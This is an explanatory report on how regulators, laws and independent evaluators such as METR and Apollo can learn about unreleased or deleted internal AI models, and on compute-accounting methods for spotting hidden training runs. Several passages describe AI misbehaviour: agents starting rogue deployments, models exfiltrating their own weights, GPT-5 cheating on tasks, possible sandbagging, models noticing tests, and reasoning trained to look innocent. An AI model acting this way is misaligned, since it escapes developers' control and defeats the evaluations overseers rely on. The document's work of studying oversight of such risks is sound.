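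Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. It must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A report on a public model could therefore reveal an unreleased one to the AI Office, though not to the public.

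Providers must also report serious incidents. The Commission counts cyberattacks related to a model, theft of its weights, and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company as serious incidents. Its definition is much broader than California's because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate models and order a company to withdraw one from the market. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

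The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as those in the Act's list of sensitive areas, until December 2027. The amendments do not appear to have changed the duty to notify the European Commission about large models.

### When is an internal model "on the market"?

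Placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to others in the EU for the first time, for example through an app or a download. But the European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in-house for work that is "essential" to a product or service the developer supplies to others, or for work that affects people's rights in the EU.

According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU AI Act, the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

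An internal model fairly clearly affects people's rights if a company uses it to decide which job applicants in Paris get an interview, and is essential to a service if it answers part of every customer's request. In the most important case, it is unclear whether Model 2 is "essential" to Anthropic's products. Anthropic's staff used it for coding and for generating data, but the company could presumably have done the same work more slowly with Mythos 5.

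Pistillo argues that the Act covers far more internal use than this, in three steps:

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. Staff seldom use a bare model. They use it inside a system with tools that let it read code, run programs and so on.
3. Under Recital 97, a model built into its developer's own system counts as being on the market once that system is in service.

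On this reading, giving engineers in the EU an internal coding agent would be enough to bring the underlying model under the Act. The Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that this exemption doesn't cover research aimed at better products. By that argument, it would cover a model built to study deception but not one that helps design next year's chatbot.

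The argument is reasonable, but its third step is weak. The next sentence of Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes "in any case". The Act's main text covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, but doesn't mention models it only puts into service. Pistillo notes, about a different recital, that a recital can't override the main text, and the same rule could count against this reading of Recital 97.

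The first step of the argument also requires that the model be used in the EU. If American engineers use a model only in San Francisco, supporters of wide coverage need a different argument, such as one based on the Act's provision on AI output used in the EU.

Pistillo calls the whole question open, but Kwon and Casper conclude from the same argument that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies. Their conclusion seems too strong given the exception. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

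### One model under all three laws

Suppose a large American developer starts training a model on January 4, 2027, when New York's law is already in force. Training takes 3 × 10^26 operations. Staff in San Francisco and New York use the model for coding and research from April 1 to September 30, and the company deletes it on October 1. The company never planned to sell the model, and no serious incident occurs. The company has already published its framework and registered in New York, and it reports every three months.

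| Event | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | No notice about the model | No notice about the model | Probably no notice |
| Staff start using it | No immediate notice | No immediate notice | Probably no notice |
| Six months of use | Two confidential summaries | Two confidential summaries | Probably no notice |
| Deletion | No notice | No notice | No notice |

The two state offices would receive summaries covering the company's assessments of internal use, probably around the end of June and the end of September. The offices might not be able to tell from the summaries that this particular model existed. The public would learn nothing, and the company could delete the model without telling anyone.

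The company would have to notify the Commission if it originally meant to sell the model in Europe. If it finished its compute estimate on December 14, the notice would be due by December 28, a week before training began. The notice would stand even if the company later cancelled the release. The public might learn of the model too, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

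The Act would probably also apply if the developer used the model to run part of a service for European customers. The developer would then have to notify the Commission and give it a full set of risk assessments, even if no customer had direct access to the model.

A slightly smaller model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would not be a "frontier model" under California or New York law, so the company would not have to include it in any summary. Its training compute would still be nine times the EU's threshold, but that matters only if the Act applies to the model.

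### How large are the gaps?

In a January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: their scope is unclear, their checks are fixed while models keep changing, and regulators know much less than companies do. The legal texts largely support these claims, but some of the details differ.

Kwon and Casper criticise both states for not defining "extensive" internal use. The criticism is fair, but the word matters less than they suggest. It appears in the rules on what a company's framework must describe, while the separate duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not. A larger problem is that neither state sets a minimum standard for the assessments, so a company largely decides in its own framework when and how thoroughly to assess a model.

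Changes to a model after it is assessed are, if anything, a bigger problem than the paper suggests. A company might assess a model in January, retrain it on its own code in February and connect it to more tools in March. The state laws require updates when a company thinks it has substantially modified a model, but only to the public reports that come with deployment. Kwon and Casper describe the laws as combining these updates with regular summaries, yet only the summaries apply to a model that stays inside the company.

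The EU's code is better here in principle, because a developer must update its report if a change, such as access to new tools, materially undermines its earlier case that the model is safe. But the developer judges whether that has happened, and many small changes could add up without any one seeming important. Reports are also required only for models on the market.

The most serious gap is in what regulators know. They can't ask about a model they have never heard of. State offices receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and these laws give them no power to check the summaries independently. New York's register helps identify companies but not their models. The EU's early notice is a partial exception because the Commission can learn of a planned model and then ask questions, but it applies only to models that a developer expects to place on the market.

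### The federal rule that no longer exists

The United States briefly had a reporting rule that would have covered the model in the example. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

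The order required companies to report on the training and how they protected it, who held the model's weights and how they were secured, and the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. This applied whether or not they released the model. In the example, the company would have had to report the model before or during training and then share its test results, but the public would not have seen the reports.

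In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. California later adopted the same compute threshold, but its law doesn't require notice of each large training run.

### What Congress might change

No federal law has replaced the order. In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

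The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to expose unreleased models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models with no release date. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would then learn about models that companies plan to release, but a company could avoid approval by keeping a model internal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also give the government evaluations and blocking powers, but would not set binding federal safety standards.

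The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. According to Kwon and Casper, the duty to cooperate could cover internal models, but the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Under that definition of deployment, a company could use a model internally for years without triggering the ban.

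The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

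## What have independent evaluators been allowed to check?

The laws on internal models rely mostly on summaries written by the companies. Independent evaluators get closer to the models than any other outsiders, but companies choose which evaluators to give access to. Until recently, an evaluator typically tested one model shortly before its release. In 2026, some developers also began letting evaluators examine their internal models, monitoring and research, whether or not a release was due. Companies still decide what to show evaluators and have some control over what they publish.

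### From one model to the whole company

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations it has done in partnership with developers since March 2023, each covering one or two named models. In a typical recent case, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

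OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside evaluators received early checkpoints and final candidates of o3. But until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Apollo, like METR, objects that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. It adds that the danger depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and that testing the model alone can't reveal those. A model may also realise it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Starting pre-release tests earlier might not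 have helped either, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that was mainly responsible.

Evaluators first looked beyond single releases when they reviewed companies' own risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic had chosen which questions the reports addressed and answered them first.

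### METR's pilot with four companies

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot assessed each company rather than a particular model, and METR designed it so that it could be repeated at intervals.

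According to METR, the work went in this order:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
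4. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish.

METR also drew on its own tests of public models, system cards, and a separate exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several.

METR concluded that the internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The companies could not veto this conclusion because their agreements gave them no right to approve the public report. They could comment on the draft, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave the evaluator less independence.

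METR acknowledges weaknesses in the pilot, including that any company could leave without public disclosure before it had approved the release of its information. A company with an alarming internal model would have had the most reason to do so. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started and dropped out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It says companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and the text does not mark these removals. A company could therefore have removed, for example, a sentence about how its engineers used an unreleased model without readers knowing.

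METR depends on good relations with the companies for access. It says this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it changed its overall finding to please anyone. But the comparisons would have been especially useful to readers who want to know which company has the strongest unreleased models.

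Each company in the pilot supplied what it presented as its most capable internal model at the time. The pilot did not search for hidden models, and the executive summary doesn't describe any independent check that the model supplied was the company's most capable.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment examined a single company in much more depth. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked on it full-time from August 12 to October 29, 2026, or roughly half a year of one person's work. By comparison, METR had about a week with some of the models it tested before release. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

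To study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also interviewed about 15 employees. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For at least some of those models, it must have relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

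According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain its main finding, the twofold speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It said the redactions, which cover most of METR's key evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than the pilot's mostly unmarked redactions, because readers at least know where the gaps are.

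The remaining public evidence is less decisive than the headline. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. From these figures alone, an outsider could reasonably infer either a large speed-up or a small one.

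The redacted evidence presumably helped METR settle on "about twice", but it wasn't conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would have let other researchers try to interpret it.

### What the private risk report added

METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and data from the longer assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

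An important question was whether AI had doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

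Anthropic's public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it sounded more certain than the company was on a question close to one of its own safety thresholds. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, so it is one of the clearest examples of what an evaluator with private access can contribute.

In October, METR separately reviewed the report's section on misalignment. That section includes Anthropic's joint assessment of Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, so an outside organisation has examined the case for using Model 2 internally.

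### Employee-like access

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what it and evaluators understand about its systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

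Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits the daily work better than the powers, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there under an agreement that Anthropic could presumably end.

Employee-like access could still help METR learn about models that nobody had thought to mention. Someone who works in the building for months may see an unfamiliar model name in an internal tool or hear colleagues mention it, which a formal request for documents would miss. But even employees don't see everything. Anthropic, for example, limits who can read its unredacted risk report. Six visitors could also miss a secret project that most employees don't know about.

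Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is a fair concern for this kind of work, because another team can't easily repeat an assessment that relies on months of conversations and private data.

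### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published seven principles for outside assessments. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That is sensible for security holes, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing finding.

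On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on passages from OpenAI reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will study | Internal material it will see | Notable limit |
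|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | Its first assessment covers only that run |
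| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, including during training | Not specified in detail | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of these projects has produced conclusions yet. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which a six-person Apollo team has four months to work inside OpenAI. Transluce's six-week project was due to start only in early December.

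METR's project may prove the most informative about unreleased models. Evaluators usually see one or two checkpoints that the company has picked as candidates for release, but METR can sample checkpoints from a single long training run and set its own priorities. It might learn when an unwanted behavior first appeared, and whether later training removed it or only made it harder to detect.

Transluce can see unreleased OpenAI models, but everything it publishes will concern released ones, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore act on a worrying result about an unreleased model without the public knowing about it.

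OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment. If the two sides disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far short of what the company had promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and considers all four organisations good choices, but agrees that the assessments don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

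OpenAI says the programme, which it calls a first phase, meets its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. It is too early to say whether OpenAI is working towards Altman's pledge or has replaced it with something weaker.

### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first to make voluntary agreements with them. Anthropic gave both governments early access to Claude Opus 4.6.

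The institutes examine unreleased versions, but those described in the companies' system cards were about to go on sale, and the testers had little time with them.

In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised how this testing worked. Voluntary agreements are especially limited for internal models, because if a company doesn't plan to release a model, there is no launch date before which to invite testers. The European Commission has the legal power to question companies, but this does not replace having staff inside them.

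### Taking a company's word

All these evaluators rely partly on assurances, which are a company's answers to questions that testing the model can't settle. For example, a company might state that it has no internal model far more capable than the one under test, or that it did not train the model in a way that would make the tests misleading.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" for METR's 2025 tests of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

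The checklist and the reasoning depend on each other. GPT-5's reasoning is good evidence of its intentions only if OpenAI did not train it to make that reasoning look innocent. METR could not tell from the text alone whether OpenAI had done this, so it had to ask the company.

The non-public evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) consisted of existing documents, written answers and interviews with staff. A company can word a written answer carefully because it knows how the evaluator will use it. An internal document written before the review is harder to tailor, and an employee answering follow-up questions may mention something the company had left out. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

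How far an evaluator can test a company's assurance depends on what the assurance covers. If a company says that METR has the same version of a model as its own staff, METR can ask to run both versions on the same tasks. If the company says it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, an evaluator with the training records can look for cases where it did. Apollo should be able to do some of this checking at OpenAI, where its access includes training data and records of the company's interventions in training.

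An assurance that no stronger model exists is much harder to check, because interviews, however many, can't rule out a hidden one. METR's figures on training compute at Anthropic might have helped, since a large run for a hidden model could show up as compute that known models don't account for. But the figures came from Anthropic, and METR would have needed another way to know that they were complete.

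Even an honest answer can go out of date within days. Mythos Preview arrived in the second week of METR's pilot, so if Anthropic had named its most capable internal model in the first week, that answer would have been wrong a week later. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which helps, but a company would have to update its answers with every important new model.

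Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can ask the company to formally attest to important information that an employee has given Apollo but that Apollo can't verify independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An official statement is riskier for OpenAI than a casual remark, because a former employee or a leaked document could later show that it was false.

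Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would extend this approach by having developers make specific safety claims that evaluators would try to verify or falsify. One such claim could be that the company's list of its large models is complete, but evaluators could test that claim only if the company made it.

None of the arrangements appears to give an evaluator the right to search for models that the company hasn't mentioned. In the pilot, each company supplied its own models. Apollo will see "selected" ones, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI stays within a single training run. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic comes closest, because METR's staff might come across an unknown model while doing other work. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has said it will publish what it requested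 and what OpenAI refused, so the public would learn if OpenAI refused a request for a full list of internal models.

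## Why can outsiders not confirm or rule out a hidden or discarded model?

Even evaluators who work inside AI companies depend on those companies to tell them which models exist. Everyone else has to rely on what is visible from outside, such as a chatbot's answers, a financial filing or a rumour. How much they can establish depends on whether the claim is that a particular model exists, that a company has nothing stronger than it has shown, or that it trained a model and discarded it.

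### What would settle each claim

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with these properties exists | The model solves new problems for an independent tester | Records of the project that the claim describes | The developer, and any evaluator with access |
| The company has no stronger model | A complete inventory, with test results for every model | One stronger model | The developer, though perhaps no single employee |
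| The company trained a model and discarded it | Training records, and an account of every copy | Records showing that the chips did other work, or that the model is still in use | The developer, its cloud provider and former staff |

A single demonstration can prove that a model exists, provided the tester knows what produced the answers. Otherwise, thousands of copies of a weaker model working together, or a person helping it, could pass for a stronger model. A claim that a hidden model exists can be refuted only if it is specific. If someone claims that a company trained a giant model at a certain data centre in May, the company can check what those chips did that month, but no record could refute a claim that it has "something incredible".

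Showing that a company has no stronger model is much harder. A list of twenty models proves that those twenty exist, but there could be a twenty-first. To show that the list is complete, the company needs a second record that accounts for all the resources it could have used, such as a log of what every chip did all year. If the listed runs used all the chip time, none was left for another large run. But a short period of post-training on a listed base model could produce a much better model and still look like an ordinary experiment.

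People would also have to agree on what "stronger" means, since Anthropic's Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

Outsiders may not get to read a developer's assurances. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it asked the company to complete an assurance checklist. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the responses. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise its redacted evidence against a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models. The public version then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing, but it didn't include the estimate.

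A discarded model may leave very little behind. The 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4 would take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. They would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a company could delete them in minutes. If it also deleted the training logs, the remaining evidence would mostly be a bill for chip time, some old emails and the memories of the people involved. Other models may have been trained on the deleted model's outputs. None of this would let anyone measure how good the deleted model was.

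"Discarded" also implies that no copy survives. Nobody can prove that, because a company can show that it wiped a particular drive but not that nobody copied the model first. Even a model that a company has publicly taken out of use, like OpenAI's prototype from the Hugging Face attack, may still exist.

### Clues from outside

Outsiders can use a public chatbot to learn only about the models connected to it. They may notice that a company has swapped one model for another, or that a model seems to have learned from a rival's. For example, the testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention this as a possible sign that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers. They put little weight on it, because GLM-5 could have learned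 to do this from AI-written text on the web. If a model had been trained on a secret model's answers, outsiders wouldn't know what name to look for.

Users also look for signs that a company is quietly testing a new model. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes speculation on August 18 that Anthropic was testing the successor to Fable 5 on some accounts. Anthropic later released that successor, Fable 5.1. But a change in a chatbot's answers can also come from new standing instructions, a different reasoning setting or chance.

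Leaks are often better evidence because they can include documents or working access. When a misconfiguration exposed Anthropic's plans for Mythos in March 2026, the company confirmed that the model existed, and the leaked drafts described it as very expensive to run. But the technology news site The Decoder could not tell whether it would be sold as "Mythos", "Capybara" or something else. Someone who saw the two names separately could easily have thought they were two secret models.

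Leaked numbers can be misleading in the same way. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Anyone who used that access could have confirmed that the models worked, but not whether they came from many separate training runs or from a few runs with many variants.

Hiring and departures are much weaker evidence. A company that advertises for fifty robotics engineers is probably planning robotics work, but the advert doesn't show that it has trained a model. Departures are even harder to interpret, since a researcher may leave because a new model alarmed them, because the company cancelled it or because another employer offered more money.

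Unnamed employees can reveal things that no document or interface would, as the sources in the November Axios report on "far more powerful" models may have done. But an employee may know one project well and wrongly assume it is the company's best.

Claims tend to lose their caveats as they spread. According to Axios, a claim on X usually starts with an account that specialises in leaks, moves to a larger account that collects them, and then reaches writers and executives who add their own theories. In mid-August 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished training "Mythos 2" and was using it to train "Mythos 3". Within about two days, AI news accounts were sharing this with siren emojis. Patel posted his theory about three days after Anthropic disclosed Model 2, so he may have been guessing from that disclosure rather than drawing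 on separate evidence.

### Could a large training run show up in the computing figures?

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips for months, but outsiders could still miss one because AI companies use far more computing than their released models account for.

Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's spending to estimate how the company divided its computing in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The other $4.5 billion paid for everything else, including experiments, artificial training data and any models that OpenAI never released.

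Even the $5 billion depends on an accounting assumption. The reports gave a research figure of $1 billion, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $1 billion higher, a difference of twice the cost of all the final runs together.

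The cost of a training run is also uncertain even when outsiders know it took place. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a total of $130 million and the high ones $1.19 billion, though the true values are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise in March 2026 for two Chinese developers that had published their spending before going public. Final runs made up 12.3% of Z.ai's spending on computing for research and development and 22.6% of MiniMax's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. All three companies spent most of this money on something other than the final runs of known models. The estimated cost of a single MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

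To turn the size of a run into money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, achieves 15% to 35% of that in pretraining, and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, could cost from $120 million to $560 million. An outsider who learned the exact cost would still not know the size of the run to within a factor of four.

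The newest estimates cover a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That range is 940,000 H100s wide, more than nine times the size of the largest cluster in the GPT-4.5 estimate. A separate calculation from spending gives 1.64 million, so the central estimate is probably about right. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

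Most of these figures are calculated from electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, apparently rounded to the nearest 0.1. By Epoch AI's figures, the rounding alone could hide about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than the low estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5.

The evidence for Anthropic is worse because the power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or one of the figures could be wrong.

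If a hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on computing, an outsider could estimate that total and subtract every known use. Any money left over might have gone to a secret model.

| | Estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | $10.0 billion | ± $2.0 billion |
| Serving customers | $4.0 billion | ± $0.8 billion |
| Final runs of known models | $0.6 billion | ± $0.3 billion |
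| Experiments and training data | $5.0 billion | ± $1.0 billion |
| Left over | $0.4 billion | ± $2.4 billion |

The 20% error in the total is about the same as the error Epoch AI allows in Anthropic's reported cloud bill. The other errors are invented. If all four errors are independent, the error in the remainder is √(2.0² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 1.0²), or about 2.4.

Suppose the company secretly trained a model on 50,000 chips for 100 days, at $2 per chip-hour. The run would cost $240 million, a tenth of the error. The outsider's $0.4 billion remainder might include this run, or it might come from a mistake in the estimate for customer service. A $5 billion hidden run would be hard to miss, so this method can rule out an enormous secret project, but not one of ordinary size.

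Financial filings make the total more exact. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing lists $5.6 billion of computing costs for the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. If the invented company published its exact total in a filing, the error in the remainder would fall only from $2.4 billion to $1.3 billion, which is still more than five times the cost of the secret run.

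Knowing how much a developer spent on training would help outsiders, but they still couldn't work out how many models it trained or how big they were. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on computing to serve users. The $4.1 billion could cover three big models or thirty small ones. Rising spending doesn't necessarily mean a bigger model, either. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was growing from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion.

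### Records that a company could not quietly change

Some researchers have tried to design records that would let an inspector check a company's training without taking its word. An early and detailed proposal came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It was meant to help governments enforce agreed limits on training, but the same machinery could expose a hidden model. It has three parts:

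1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

Snapshots can work even if the inspector checks only a few. Suppose a secret run uses 2% of a company's chips, and the inspector looks at 200 snapshots chosen at random. The chance that all 200 miss the run is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. Deleting the model afterwards wouldn't hide the run if the snapshots survived. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips' software and that the inspector can recognise an undeclared model. Shavit presents a design and a list of technical problems to solve, not a working system.

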